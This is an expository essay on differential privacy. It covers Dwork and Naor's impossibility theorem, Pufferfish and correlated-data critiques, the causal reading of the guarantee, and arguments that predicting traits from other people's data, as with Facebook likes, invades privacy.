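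The analyst succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the small chance that the database contains no breach of the right length. Someone who has only the hint succeeds with probability at most μ + η + 2^−ℓ. Here μ is the chance of producing a breach from the release without any hint, and η is the extractor's error. The gap between the two is therefore at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

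Suppose γ and μ are both 1%, η is 0.1% and the secret is ℓ = 20 bits long. The analyst succeeds at least 99% of the time, and the person with only the hint at most 1.1% of the time. The answers must be unpredictable enough to hide the secret, which takes a min-entropy of about 3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/η) = 80 bits. A dozen independent counts would provide this if each was equally likely to take any of 128 values.

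Adding noise to the answers does not prevent the attack, but it means the hint writer cannot know which noisy answers the analyst will see, or which random bits r the analyst will compute from them. Dwork and Naor solve this with a fuzzy extractor, which produces r along with a public string that lets anyone recover r from any answers close to the original ones. The hint writer runs the release procedure in private, derives r and the public string from the resulting noisy answers, and puts the string into the hint. The analyst's answers are close enough to the hint writer's to yield the same r. The theorem therefore applies to differentially private releases too, as long as they are accurate enough to be useful. Nor can anyone rely on the attack requiring too much computation, because if the hint writer can find a breach efficiently, the rest of the work is easy.

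The formal theorem concerns secrets found in the database, but the random bits used to hide them come from the published answers and can hide any string. Someone who knows a fact about a person who never took part can hide that fact in the same way, and the analyst can recover it. Dwork considers this the more surprising half of the result.

Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea*, give an everyday version. An official lets slip that someone made a donation twice the size of the average gift to a charity called Blue Angels. Like many charities, Blue Angels publishes its total donations and its number of donors. If 400 people gave $60,000, the average gift was $150, so anyone who heard the remark can work out that the person gave $300, even though that person gave to a different charity and was never in the Blue Angels data.

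Encryption can meet its version of the standard because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A statistical database has no such key, because the person it is meant to inform is also the person who might misuse it. Whoever writes the hint knows what readers will learn from the database and can use that as a secret shared with them.

The theorem proves only that a harmful hint exists, which is enough to rule out a guarantee that holds whatever outside information a reader has. Dwork and Naor describe their attacker as "arguably contrived", and the hint has to come from someone who already knows the secret. The theorem does not show that ordinary readers with ordinary knowledge will often uncover secrets this way, and weaker promises that assume something about what readers know may still be possible.

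### From an absolute promise to a relative one

Dalenius's aim compares what a reader knows about Gross before and after seeing the results. Dwork and McSherry responded with differential privacy, which instead compares the results with and without her record and makes any given disclosure about equally likely in the two cases. Dwork writes that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the presence of the person's data will not be what causes it, and nothing the person does or doesn't do could have prevented it.

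Dwork gives the example of an insurance company that consults the database before deciding whether to insure Gross. Suppose that, given the noise in the results, the company would refuse her 20% of the time if her record were not there. At ε = 0.1, adding her record can move that rate only to between 18.1% and 22.1%, however the company makes its decision. A larger ε gives a weaker guarantee. In *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, Dwork mentions 0.01, 0.1 and "in some cases" the natural logarithms of 2 or 3 as typical values. With the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, the refusal rate could rise from 20% to 60%.

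The definition covers every set of outputs, so it applies to refusal of insurance and also to harms that nobody has thought of, including harms to people other than the one deciding whether to take part. Dwork also argues that if taking part adds almost no risk, people have little reason to refuse or to give false answers, which improves the statistics for everyone.

The comparison still works when people cannot refuse to take part. Everyone knows that a census includes nearly all residents, so there is no point in hiding whether a person took part. For such cases Dwork suggests the replace-one convention, which protects people's answers but not the fact that they took part.

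### A smoker who stays out of the study

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) also uses the example of the insurer that raises a smoker's premium whether or not the smoker took part in the study. Dwork calls the smoker Mary and attributes the harm to the finding that smoking causes cancer, not to Mary's participation.

Suppose that the insurer at first thinks Mary has a 1% chance of getting lung cancer in the next twenty years. The study follows about 10,000 smokers, and 1,499 of them, not counting Mary, get the disease. The researchers publish the count with Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1. Leaving the noise aside for a moment, there are three cases:

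| Mary's choice and health | Exact count | Insurer's estimate of her risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the study | 1,499 | 14.99% |
| Enrols and stays healthy | 1,499 | 14.99% |
| Enrols and gets cancer | 1,500 | 15.00% |

The insurer's estimate rises by about 14 percentage points in every case, and Mary's record accounts for at most 0.01 of a point. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people, or 0.14 points, so it hides her contribution while barely affecting the finding. If each case of cancer costs the insurer $100,000, its expected cost for Mary rises from $1,000 to about $15,000, and her enrolling can add at most $10 to that.

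The finding can also help Mary. In Dwork's version, she learns that smoking causes cancer and joins a programme to quit. Dwork regards such benefits as the whole point of a medical study, and they come from the same finding that raises Mary's premium. A rule that kept the insurer from learning anything about smokers would also keep Mary and her doctor from learning of the risk.

### A person's secrets and secrets about a person

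McSherry put the same idea in terms of who can keep a secret. A secret belongs to a person if they can keep it by withholding their data. Other facts are only secrets about a person, because people can discover them without that person's data. In McSherry's wording, differential privacy conceals the data that come from each individual but not the data about each individual. Mary's exact diagnosis, as she reported it to the study, is her secret, but the fact that she probably has a high risk of cancer is a secret about her.

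McSherry explained this in comments on Mittal's post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* (2016), which argued that the guarantee breaks down when people's records are related (see the next section). On the smoking example, McSherry suggested that learning about a health risk "may not even count" as a privacy matter if researchers would have learned it without the person's data, but called this "probably a lot more debatable" than the need to state the guarantee correctly.

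The needs of science also support this view. Any finding about people in general changes the probability of something about each of them, so a ban on such changes would forbid the finding. Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013) note in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* that Dalenius's definition would rule out learning that smoking is linked to cancer, because anyone who learns it can tell that a known smoker is more likely to have the disease. They assume that learning such a fact violates nobody's privacy, because learning such facts is the main purpose of many studies and because it seems odd to call something a violation of a person's privacy if it happens whether or not they take part. Experts who defended the use of differential privacy in the US census took the same position in a 2021 open letter, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

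Bassily and colleagues share this premise but reject the founders' assumption of a strong adversary. If Facebook published the exact average income of its users, they argue, nobody could use it to learn one user's income without implausibly precise knowledge of millions of others. Their framework compares the real release with one computed from a "scrubbed" dataset, which leaves out the person's record, and requires the two to look alike to an observer who is uncertain about the data. If the framework allows for every possible state of the observer's knowledge, it is equivalent to differential privacy. With narrower assumptions, it can permit exact sums with no noise. But the protection then depends on those assumptions being right, and the privacy losses from several releases no longer add up automatically. One can therefore hold that general findings are harmless without accepting the rest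 of differential privacy.

They also give an example of how much the choice of comparison matters. The records in a dataset are either all close to +1 or all close to −1, with equal probability, depending on some unknown fact about the world. The data holder publishes only which of the two values the records are near. A reader who began with a 50% chance that Alice's value is near +1 is now almost certain whether it is. Under a before-and-after comparison, this is a nearly total breach of everyone's privacy, even for people whose data nobody used. Under a comparison with and without Alice's record, there is no breach, because the published answer would almost certainly be the same.

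Under the before-and-after comparison, a release that reveals a fact about Alice also breaches her privacy only towards readers who did not already know that fact. In the framework of Bassily and colleagues, by contrast, a release that is safe against a well-informed observer is also safe against one who knows less. This is an advantage for anyone who has to certify a release without knowing who will read it. But it does not show that the before-and-after comparison is mistaken about privacy, because in ordinary life, too, telling people what they already know discloses nothing.

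### What the theorem proves and what it leaves to choice

Two parts of the founders' case are mathematical results. No useful release can protect people against every possible piece of outside information, and a differentially private release limits what a person's own record adds to any risk. Neither result implies that the added risk is the only thing that matters for privacy. Since absolute protection is impossible, one could also promise less accurate inferences about especially sensitive traits, or protection against readers with limited knowledge. Dwork leaves room for such promises in *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, writing only that the height example and the fact that its victim need not be in the database suggest a new goal.

 

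There are good arguments for this view. Lipton and Regan ask what an organisation that runs a database can reasonably be held responsible for. It controls what it does with Mary's record, but not what her relatives publish, what other studies find or what an official lets slip, so it can keep a promise about her record. A right to block inferences about her would also give her a say over other people's data. For example, a close relative's genome reveals much of one's own, and McSherry asks whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep their own genome secret.

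The comparison also depends on the choice to remove only one person at a time. No single record among the 10,000 smokers made a difference, yet the finding exists only because thousands of them enrolled. Bassily and colleagues show that other baselines are possible. When several schools contribute data on their pupils, a school might want a guarantee that nobody can learn more about a pupil than if the whole school had stayed out. That guarantee is stronger and would generally require more noise, but it protects patterns that a guarantee based on removing a single pupil would not.

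The argument from science works only against a ban on every change in belief, and few people want such a ban. Someone could accept the study of smoking and still object when a company uses a pattern in other people's data to predict that a particular woman is pregnant or ill. Critics who regard such predictions as an invasion of privacy, discussed in a later section, can accept both the theorem and the guarantee. They disagree with the founders' view that a disclosure is not a loss of privacy if it was unavoidable. Mary's inability to prevent the disclosure is a reason not to blame the study's handling of her record, but it is also a reason for her to feel that she has no control.

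In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork observes that people usually understand a loss of privacy as a failure to control access to information, its flow or the purposes for which others use it. Differential privacy addresses how to publish statistics about confidential data, a problem that would remain even if all of these were under control. No choice of ε determines whether an insurer may charge Mary more because of what a study found about other smokers, since that is a question about the purposes for which information is used.

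## The view that privacy must also hold when people's records are related

The founders compare the real world with one in which Mary's record is missing and everyone else's is unchanged. This works well for a study of strangers. But some records contain information about other people, such as a brother's genome, a case of flu caught at home, or a friendship that began with someone else's introduction. One group of critics argues that deleting a person's record from such data leaves much of the information about that person in place, and that a privacy guarantee should protect it.

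### The no-free-lunch theorem

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued for this view in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), responding to the common claim that differential privacy protects people without assuming anything about the data. Informally, their theorem is that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what an attacker knows (Machanavajjhala, *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, 2012).

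The formal version concerns a sensitive question with k possible answers, such as which of k values an attribute of Bob's has. A release counts as useful if there are k databases, D₁ to Dₖ, that its output can distinguish. This means that there are non-overlapping sets of outputs, S₁ to Sₖ, and the output for each Dᵢ falls in Sᵢ with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is small. Suppose the sensitive question has a different answer in each of these databases. The theorem states that there is then a distribution of the data under which all k answers are equally likely before the release, but an attacker who sees the release guesses the right one with probability at least 1 − γ.

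To prove this, let the distribution pick each of the k databases with probability 1/k, so that every answer is equally likely before the attacker sees the output. The attacker, who knows the distribution, finds the set Sᵢ that contains the output and guesses the answer that is true in Dᵢ. This guess is right whenever the output falls in the real database's set, which happens with probability at least 1 − γ.

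The condition that the answers differ is easy to meet, because a useful count can distinguish databases with very different numbers of patients, and giving Bob a different attribute in each database changes no count by more than 1. This attacker needs only to know a pattern in the data, whereas Dwork and Naor's attacker needed a hint from someone who already knew the secret.

Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, restate the best-known example from the 2011 paper. Bob is in a medical database and has a sensitive attribute with a value from 1 to k. The data come from a distribution in which there are exactly j × 10,000 cancer patients whenever Bob's value is j. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1. If it publishes 29,988, an attacker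 divides by 10,000, rounds to the nearest whole number and concludes that Bob's value is 3. The attacker is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5,000 in either direction, which has probability e^−500, or about one in 10^217.

The hospital has kept its promise. If all the other records stay fixed, changing Bob's record moves the count by at most 1 and changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105. But under this distribution, Bob's value cannot go from 3 to 4 unless 10,000 other records change too. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for a group of 10,000 people is ε = 1,000, which is practically no protection.

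The example is artificial, since nothing ties one man's attribute to the health of tens of thousands of strangers. The theorem shows that any useful release fails to protect privacy under some distribution, but it doesn't show whether real data resemble that distribution.

### Whether deleting a record removes the person

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proposed checking, for real data, whether deleting a person's record removes all evidence that the person took part, since a privacy definition should hide that evidence. Deleting the record is enough in a survey of unrelated people, but it may not be in a social network. Suppose Bob joins a network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends on it. Deleting Bob's account and all his friendships still leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist without him. If Bob made many introductions, he leaves behind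 a cluster of people who all know one another. Even the strictest privacy unit for networks, a person along with all their friendships, does not cover these links.

Infectious disease has the same structure. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), which Kifer co-wrote, considers a medical dataset in which one person may have infected close relatives, who then infected others. Even if that person's record is removed, the other records give strong clues about it. Since one contagious person could in principle affect everyone, the only completely safe comparison is with an empty database. But a release that looks almost the same as one from an empty database would tell people almost nothing, so the data would no longer be useful. The alternative is to make assumptions about how strongly people's records depend on one another, and later definitions differ mainly in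 how they do this.

### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own answer, published in 2012, is a framework called Pufferfish. The data holder first lists the secrets to protect, in mutually exclusive pairs such as "Bob has cancer" and "Bob does not have cancer". The holder then chooses a set Θ of plausible distributions, each of which describes how the whole dataset might have arisen, including how people's records are related. A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ in either order, every distribution θ in Θ that gives both a chance of being true, and every output ω,

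Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ].

The Pufferfish definition resembles that of differential privacy, but its probabilities come from the data as well as the noise. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ only in Bob's record, while Pufferfish compares two possible secrets about Bob and lets the other records vary with them as θ predicts. If an observer's beliefs match one of the distributions in Θ, the output can therefore change their odds on a secret by at most a factor of e^ε. If Θ contains exactly the distributions in which people's records are independent, the result is ordinary differential privacy.

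In the cancer example, suppose Bob's attribute has five possible values, so the count lies between 10,000 and 50,000. Hiding the difference between the lowest and highest values at ε = 0.1 takes noise of scale 40,000/0.1 = 400,000. That much noise makes the count useless, but Pufferfish works better when the relationships are weaker. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) gives the examples of hair colour, which runs in families, and flu, which spreads within communities. Treating a family or community as one privacy unit protects everyone in it, but the noise becomes unmanageable as the group grows. With Pufferfish, the data holder can specify how contagious the flu is and add only as much noise as that requires.

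*Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) named the lack of suitable mechanisms as the main obstacle to using Pufferfish. According to *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025), finding the right amount of noise is NP-hard even for modest datasets, so nobody knows an efficient general method, and existing implementations handle only very small releases.

A more serious problem, according to Bai and colleagues, is that Pufferfish has no general rule for composition. In one of their examples, the data consist of at least three secret bits, and the only plausible distribution is a series of fair coin flips. With three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the mechanism reveals with probability one half whether x₂ and x₃ each differ from x₁. Otherwise, it reveals whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Either answer alone leaves each bit at exactly 50%, so the mechanism is perfectly private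 under Pufferfish, with ε = 0. But an observer who gets both answers can work out every bit. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first answer shows that x₂ differs from x₁ and x₃ does not, so exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is 1. The second shows that the number of 1s is even, so x₁ must be 1, which makes x₂ 0 and x₃ 1. On average, it takes three runs of the mechanism to reveal the entire dataset.

Listing more secrets does not necessarily help, since this example already protects every bit. Adding distributions to Θ that are close to the original guess may not help either. In another of their examples, the mechanism has a finite ε for a range of distributions and still reveals the secret after an average of three runs. To get reliable composition this way, the data holder would have to include distributions they consider unrealistic, which ruins accuracy.

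Bai and colleagues prove that the ε values of Pufferfish mechanisms add up in the usual way, and still do so after post-processing, only if the mechanisms also satisfy inequalities of the same form as those of differential privacy. In practice, a data holder can therefore take an existing differentially private mechanism and run it with a smaller ε to account for related records. How much smaller depends on an "influence curve". Someone with an infectious disease, for example, is very likely to infect a few family members, fairly likely to infect some friends and slightly likely to infect a larger number of acquaintances. The curve gives, for each number b, the largest factor a by which the person can still change the chances of everyone outside the b most affected people. The data holder needs only an upper bound on the curve, but a loose bound means more noise.

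### How leakage grows with correlation

In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) keep the differentially private mechanism and ask how much an observer with given prior beliefs can learn from it about one person's record. The largest factor by which an output can shift those beliefs is e raised to the power of their inferential privacy parameter. This parameter equals ε when people's records are independent, but it can be much larger when they are related.

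Two people are enough to show this. Suppose that each has a 0 or a 1, equally often, and that a data holder publishes the sum with Laplace noise of scale 10, so that ε = 0.1. The most revealing outputs are those above 2 or below 0. Any value above 2 is e^0.1 times likelier for each additional 1 in the data. If the two people's values agree 90% of the time, such an output has a relative likelihood of

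- 0.9 × e^0.2 + 0.1 × e^0.1 ≈ 1.210 if the first person has a 1;
- 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e^0.1 ≈ 1.011 if the first person has a 0.

The ratio is about 1.197, or e^0.18, so the inferential privacy parameter is 0.18. It would be 0.1 if the values were unrelated and 0.2 if they always agreed.

Ghosh and Kleinberg found an exact formula for the worst-case leakage in larger groups when the values are binary and the correlations are never negative, as is typical of inherited traits and contagious diseases. The formula comes from the physics of magnets. Each person corresponds to a particle that tends to point the same way as its neighbours, and the published result acts like an external magnetic field of strength ε/2. How strongly the particles line up with the field determines the worst-case leakage. The standard method of adding Laplace noise to a sum leaks the most of any mechanism with the same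 ε, so a limit proven for it holds for all the others.

When people's records are strongly related, a data holder cannot assume that a slightly larger ε means only slightly more leakage. As ε rises from zero, leakage can increase gradually until ε reaches a critical point and then jump, and the jump becomes sharper as the number of people grows. Similarly, in a magnet with strong enough connections between particles, a tiny increase in the field can tip nearly all of them over at once. For other kinds of data, Ghosh and Kleinberg prove an upper limit on leakage that depends on ε and on the overall strength of a matrix recording how much each person's value influences each other person's. Leakage stays modest if the correlations are weak or if each person has strong ties to only a few others.

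Their approach adds no noise beyond what differential privacy requires, but the limit is only as reliable as the assumptions about what observers believe. They do not think every such inference needs preventing, and give the smoking study as an example. They are concerned about releases such as a machine learning model containing thousands of decision trees, whose details might reflect private information about the people in the study.

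### Dependent differential privacy and the Gowalla attack

In *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016) set out to show that correlated records are a problem in practice. They used data from February 2009 to October 2010 from Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations by checking in at places. They selected users with at least ten check-ins in or around New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles, which left 6,969 users with 98,802 check-ins and 47,502 friendships. They described each user by the coordinates of the six places the user visited most. In their scenario, a data holder sorts the users into eight clusters by location and publishes the centres of the clusters with Laplace noise.

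The attacker wants to know where one user goes and has the location records of all 6,968 others. For each possible answer, the attacker calculates where the cluster centres would have been and how likely the noise was to turn them into the published ones, then multiplies that likelihood by a prior probability. One version of the attacker bases the prior on where the other users go in general. The other knows who is friends with whom and gives extra weight to places near the user's friends, because friends tend to visit places closer together.

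Liu and colleagues measured how much the attack reduced uncertainty about the user's locations. The initial uncertainty was 8.38 bits, equivalent to about 330 equally likely possibilities. They proved that the reduction is at most ε for an attacker who ignores friendships. The attacker who used friendships exceeded this limit and also estimated the locations with smaller distance errors. Even with the records of only 3,500 other users, this attacker learned more than one who had all the records but ignored friendships. They concluded that the attack violates the guarantee of differential privacy.

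The experiment does not support that conclusion. The starting figure of 8.38 bits leaves out the friendships, so the measured reduction includes whatever the friendships and the friends' locations reveal by themselves. Frank McSherry asked about this in comments on Mittal's post about the paper. Liu replied that the leakage to an attacker who uses friendships is above zero even when ε is zero. At that setting the published centres are pure noise, so this part of the leakage cannot come from them. The definition also ensures that if an attacker already has everyone else's records, the centres can improve the attacker's odds by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely those records are related to the target's. The attacker with 3,500 records is a better test, because the centres could reveal something about friends whose records the attacker lacks, and through them about the target. But the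 reported figures do not separate this from what the attacker already knew.

The paper's definition does not depend on the attack. Two datasets are normally neighbours if one person's record differs. Under dependent differential privacy, they are neighbours if one person's record differs and up to L − 1 related records have changed as a result. The simplest way to satisfy this is to multiply the noise by L, as though the related records were all copies. Liu and colleagues reduce the noise with a dependence coefficient between 0 and 1, which measures how much a change in one person's record affects another's. In their example, one person's value lies between 0 and 1, and the other's is half of the first plus half of an independent random number. Changing the first value from 0 to 1 changes the sum of the two values by 1.5. The noise therefore needs a scale of 1.5/ε, compared with 1/ε for ordinary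 differential privacy and 2/ε for the simplest method.

At ε = 0.9, the new method put nearly 80% of the Gowalla users in the right cluster and classified the people in a standard dataset of 30,269 profiles by salary with 85% accuracy. Both figures were more than double those of earlier methods for dependent data. These gains depend on knowing the coefficients, and the researchers assumed that the data holder and the attacker both know them exactly. They also considered only relationships between pairs of records. For the salary data, they counted people with similar profiles as related and reused a formula for how far apart friends tend to be. On the Gowalla data, the leakage rose only a little when they underestimated the coefficients by 10% or 20%. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* notes that the noise in such schemes grows roughly in proportion to the length of a series of measurements,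 which makes them impractical for long series of frequently collected data.

### McSherry's reply

McSherry mainly objected to the paper's claim that the guarantees of differential privacy mechanisms rely on the assumption that people's records are independent. He replied that this is untrue because the promise about taking part holds however the records are related. An assumption of independence would also be impossible to check. Liu and colleagues want to protect facts that a person cannot keep secret by withholding their data. McSherry called this "a fine thing to study" but a different and stronger guarantee. He drafted a new abstract for them that keeps the attack but drops the claim about independence.

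Mittal accepted most of this and agreed that the stronger definitions reduce to differential privacy when withholding data is enough to keep a secret. But Mittal thinks that it usually isn't enough in social, communication and genetic data, and that engineers apply differential privacy to such data without considering this, so users may not get the protection they expect. By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed much more about which guarantee deserves attention than about the mathematics.

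A similar defence answers another well-known example, in which someone has already published exact facts about the data. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints*, a blog post, describes a company with m salary levels that once revealed exactly how many more people are on each level than on level 1. It now publishes a noisy count for every level. Subtracting the known difference from each noisy count gives m separate estimates of the number on level 1, and their average is very accurate. With 100 levels and ε = 1, its standard deviation is about 0.14 people, so rounding almost always gives the exact number. An attacker who knows everyone's salary except Alice's can then tell whether she is on level 1. But even if the company left Alice out of the noisy counts, the attacker could combine them with the old differences and work out the original number. This attacker does not even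 need the noisy counts, because the old differences and the other salaries are enough. The harm comes from the earlier release, although the noisy counts make it possible for people who know less.

*Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) repeats the wording that McSherry objected to, that the original definition gives meaningful guarantees only for independent records. Saeidian and colleagues make a more careful claim. Their measure, pointwise maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can improve an attacker's chance of guessing any feature of the data. If records are independent, limiting this leakage to ε for each record is equivalent to ε-differential privacy. If they are correlated, some differentially private mechanisms leak almost as much about a record as publishing it without noise would, even when ε is tiny. Like Dalenius's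 comparison, this measure compares what an attacker can infer before and after seeing the output, so McSherry could accept the theorem and say that differential privacy never promised to limit this kind of leakage.

### Ada, Byron and the difference between cause and association

In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) explain why experts disagree about what differential privacy assumes, even though its mathematical definition is precise. They list some papers that say it requires independent records, some that say it requires a strong adversary, and some that say it requires neither. They trace the disagreement to the word "changing", which can have two meanings in the common summary that changing one person's data barely changes the output.

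Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a survey about a genetic disease that Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining. Conditioning on Ada's data point means comparing cases in which it happens to be positive with cases in which it happens to be negative. Byron's data point also tends to differ between these cases, because he inherits genes from her, so the output reflects Ada's status through both data points. Intervening means changing Ada's data point while keeping everything else the same, including Byron's, as in an experiment. Differential privacy limits the effect of this change on the output to ε, whether or not their data points are related. Tschantz and colleagues prove that limiting the effect of such interventions to ε, for every possible distribution of the data, is equivalent to ε-differential privacy. Applying the same limit to conditioning is a stronger requirement,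 which follows from differential privacy only with an extra assumption, such as independence between data points.

Changing Ada's actual health status, rather than just her data point, can have a larger effect. If a scientist could give her the disease before Byron was born, the output could change both through her data point and through Byron's, since his genes depend on hers. Each route can contribute up to ε, so the total effect can reach 2ε. At ε = 0.1, the probability of an output could change by a factor of up to 1.22, compared with 1.105 for a change to her data point alone. Giving Byron the disease would affect only his own data point, because a son's genes don't affect his mother's, so the limit for him stays at ε.

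McSherry distinguishes secrets that come from a person, such as Ada's data point, from secrets about a person, such as her health status. Differential privacy limits the causal effect of Ada's data point on the output. The output can still be strongly associated with her health status, because two things can be correlated without one causing the other.

### What the causal reading leaves to judgement

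Under the causal reading, differential privacy limits the effect of a person's data point, and that guarantee does not need independent records. Whether this effect is the right thing to limit is a separate question. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's test for social networks is also about cause and effect, but the cause is an earlier event, Bob's decision to join the network. That decision affects both his own record and the friendships he brings about, and a limit on the effect of his record does not cover those friendships. In their cancer example, by contrast, Bob's attribute does not cause anyone's cancer, and only the assumed distribution connects the two. Someone could reasonably want protection from the effects of Bob's joining but not from every pattern that happens to match his attribute.

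Limiting the causal effect of health status on the output would also not fully address the worries of people like Byron. His status affects the output only through his own record, but an observer who learns something about Ada from the survey also learns something about him. Limiting what the observer can infer about Byron would again require assumptions about the data, as Pufferfish does. Bailie and Gong (2024), in *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy*, accordingly treat differential privacy and Pufferfish as related but conceptually distinct, and note that researchers still dispute how to interpret them.

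Adding causal language to definitions that assume a less knowledgeable attacker does not make them safe either. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, examines the framework of Bassily and colleagues, which compares a release with one made without the target's record. If every record in a dataset has a duplicate, whoever makes the second release can fill in the missing record from its copy, so publishing the whole dataset counts as private. The thesis then tries a causal version, in which the target's record is changed after the data are generated and its duplicate stays the same. Adam Smith found a counterexample to this version, in which every record appears three times. A mechanism can detect that one copy differs from the other two, correct it and publish everything. Changing a single record doesn't affect the output, so the mechanism satisfies the definition. Ordinary differential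 privacy rules out this mechanism because the guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including those without copies.

The thesis proposes to specify what the attacker may know separately from what is sensitive, so the data holder must choose both. For example, people might vote in a referendum in pairs whose members often vote the same way. The data holder could treat both votes as a single secret and assume that the attacker knows neither. Alternatively, the data holder could assume that the attacker knows one vote and protect only whether the other person voted the same way. The second choice permits a more accurate release, but the attacker can make a good guess at the second vote from the first. The mathematics does not determine which choice the voters would want.

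Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) make such a choice in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* for people who ask to have a record deleted, as European and Californian privacy laws allow. They argue that deletion should also limit what the remaining records reveal about the deleted one. In their model, each record in a series has the value 0 or 1 and depends only on the one before, as daily location data might. The data holder publishes each remaining record exactly or withholds it, and tries to publish as many as possible while keeping the leakage below a chosen limit.

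Massny and colleagues use the example of a series in which a 0 is followed by a 1 only 1% of the time, and a 1 is followed by a 0 80% of the time. The 1s are rare and brief, like visits to a clinic. A 1 immediately after the deleted record is 20 times as likely if the deleted record was a 1 as if it was a 0. Two steps after the deleted record the factor is about 4, after three steps it is about 1.6, and after four it is 1.1. A 0 immediately after the deleted record is only 1.24 times as likely if the deleted record was a 0 as if it was a 1. If the limit is a factor of 1.25, the data holder must withhold any 1 in the first three steps, but a 0 by itself would be harmless. If the data holder withheld only the 1s, though, every gap would reveal a 1, so the best procedure also withholds some of the 0s at random. The paper shows how to calculate the best probabilities step by step, but the data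 holder must know exactly how each record depends on the one before.

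## The view that predicting a person's secrets is itself an invasion of privacy

Some critics object even to predictions that a company makes about a person from strangers' data. If a retailer works out that a customer is pregnant, they argue, it has invaded her privacy, whoever supplied the data that its model learned from. These critics go further than those in the previous section, who want to protect facts that leak through a person's relatives, friends and other contacts.

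Those who hold this view argue that people keep some things private because they want to choose who knows them, and that an accurate prediction takes away that choice much as a stolen medical file would. A company can also act on the prediction as it would on the file, by raising a price, turning down a job application or sending coupons for baby clothes to the family home. A customer can't prevent this by staying out of the training data, because a model can learn enough from other people who resemble her. A guarantee that limits the effect of her own record therefore doesn't protect her from the prediction.

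### Private traits from Facebook likes

The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes (an average of 170 per person), profile details and answers to psychological tests. The researchers condensed each person's likes into 100 numbers, based on which likes tend to go together. They used these numbers to predict traits and checked the predictions on volunteers whose data they had not used to build the model.

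Their scores give the chance that the model correctly tells apart two randomly chosen people, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Groups | Score |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Users whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 60% |

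Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied mostly on less obvious signs, such as liking a particular musical or cosmetics brand.

A model with a score of 88% might correctly flag 80% of gay men and wrongly flag 20% of heterosexual men, so the score is not the percentage of men it labels correctly. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, it would flag 40 correctly and 190 wrongly, so only about one flagged man in six would be gay. Where homosexuality is a crime, the wrongly flagged men could be in danger too.

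Later studies found such predictions could be accurate enough to be useful. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a model based on likes judged people's personalities more accurately than their friends did. It needed about 10 likes to outdo a colleague and about 300 to outdo a spouse. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues showed advertisements to 3.5 million people, chosen by the personality traits associated with their likes. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Chatbots can now guess similar attributes from ordinary writing, as a later section explains.

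One reply to these findings is that people can protect themselves by controlling what they reveal, since a prediction changes when its inputs change. In a 2017 study of Facebook likes, Daizhuo Chen and colleagues found that users usually had to hide only a small share of their likes to block an inference, and that wrong inferences were easier to block than correct ones. But they also found that a company could make a simple change to its model that forced users to hide far more. Users would also need to know which inferences a company was drawing and which likes affected them. This defence is weaker still for people who never joined the network. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, notes that Facebook has built "shadow profiles" of such people from its users' data and the connections between users and non-users.

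### Privacy that depends on other people

The law usually treats privacy as something each person manages alone, by agreeing or refusing to share information. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work, mentions consumer genetics companies, which ask one person for permission to process a genetic profile although it also concerns that person's relatives. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, start from the premise that what people disclose can reveal as much about others as about themselves, often without their realising it. They distinguish three ways in which this happens:

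- Ties: an observer learns about someone through their family, friends or associates, as when a cousin's DNA test reveals a family's risk of disease.
- Similarities: an observer knows a trait of some people and assumes that others who resemble them share it. The Facebook predictions work this way.
- Differences: other people's disclosures make someone stand out. If most drivers let an insurer track their driving, for example, it may suspect that those who refuse drive badly.

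Barocas and Levy argue that these dependencies raise different moral concerns and fall under different areas of law, so no single rule would suit them all. They propose identifying the mechanism in each case and choosing legal or technical measures to match.

Their categories help show the limits of differential privacy. When a prediction is based on similarity, differential privacy can protect every contributor's record while the model exposes someone else. In the driving example, it could hide each tracked driver's habits in the insurer's published statistics, but the insurer would still know who had refused tracking, because it asked them.

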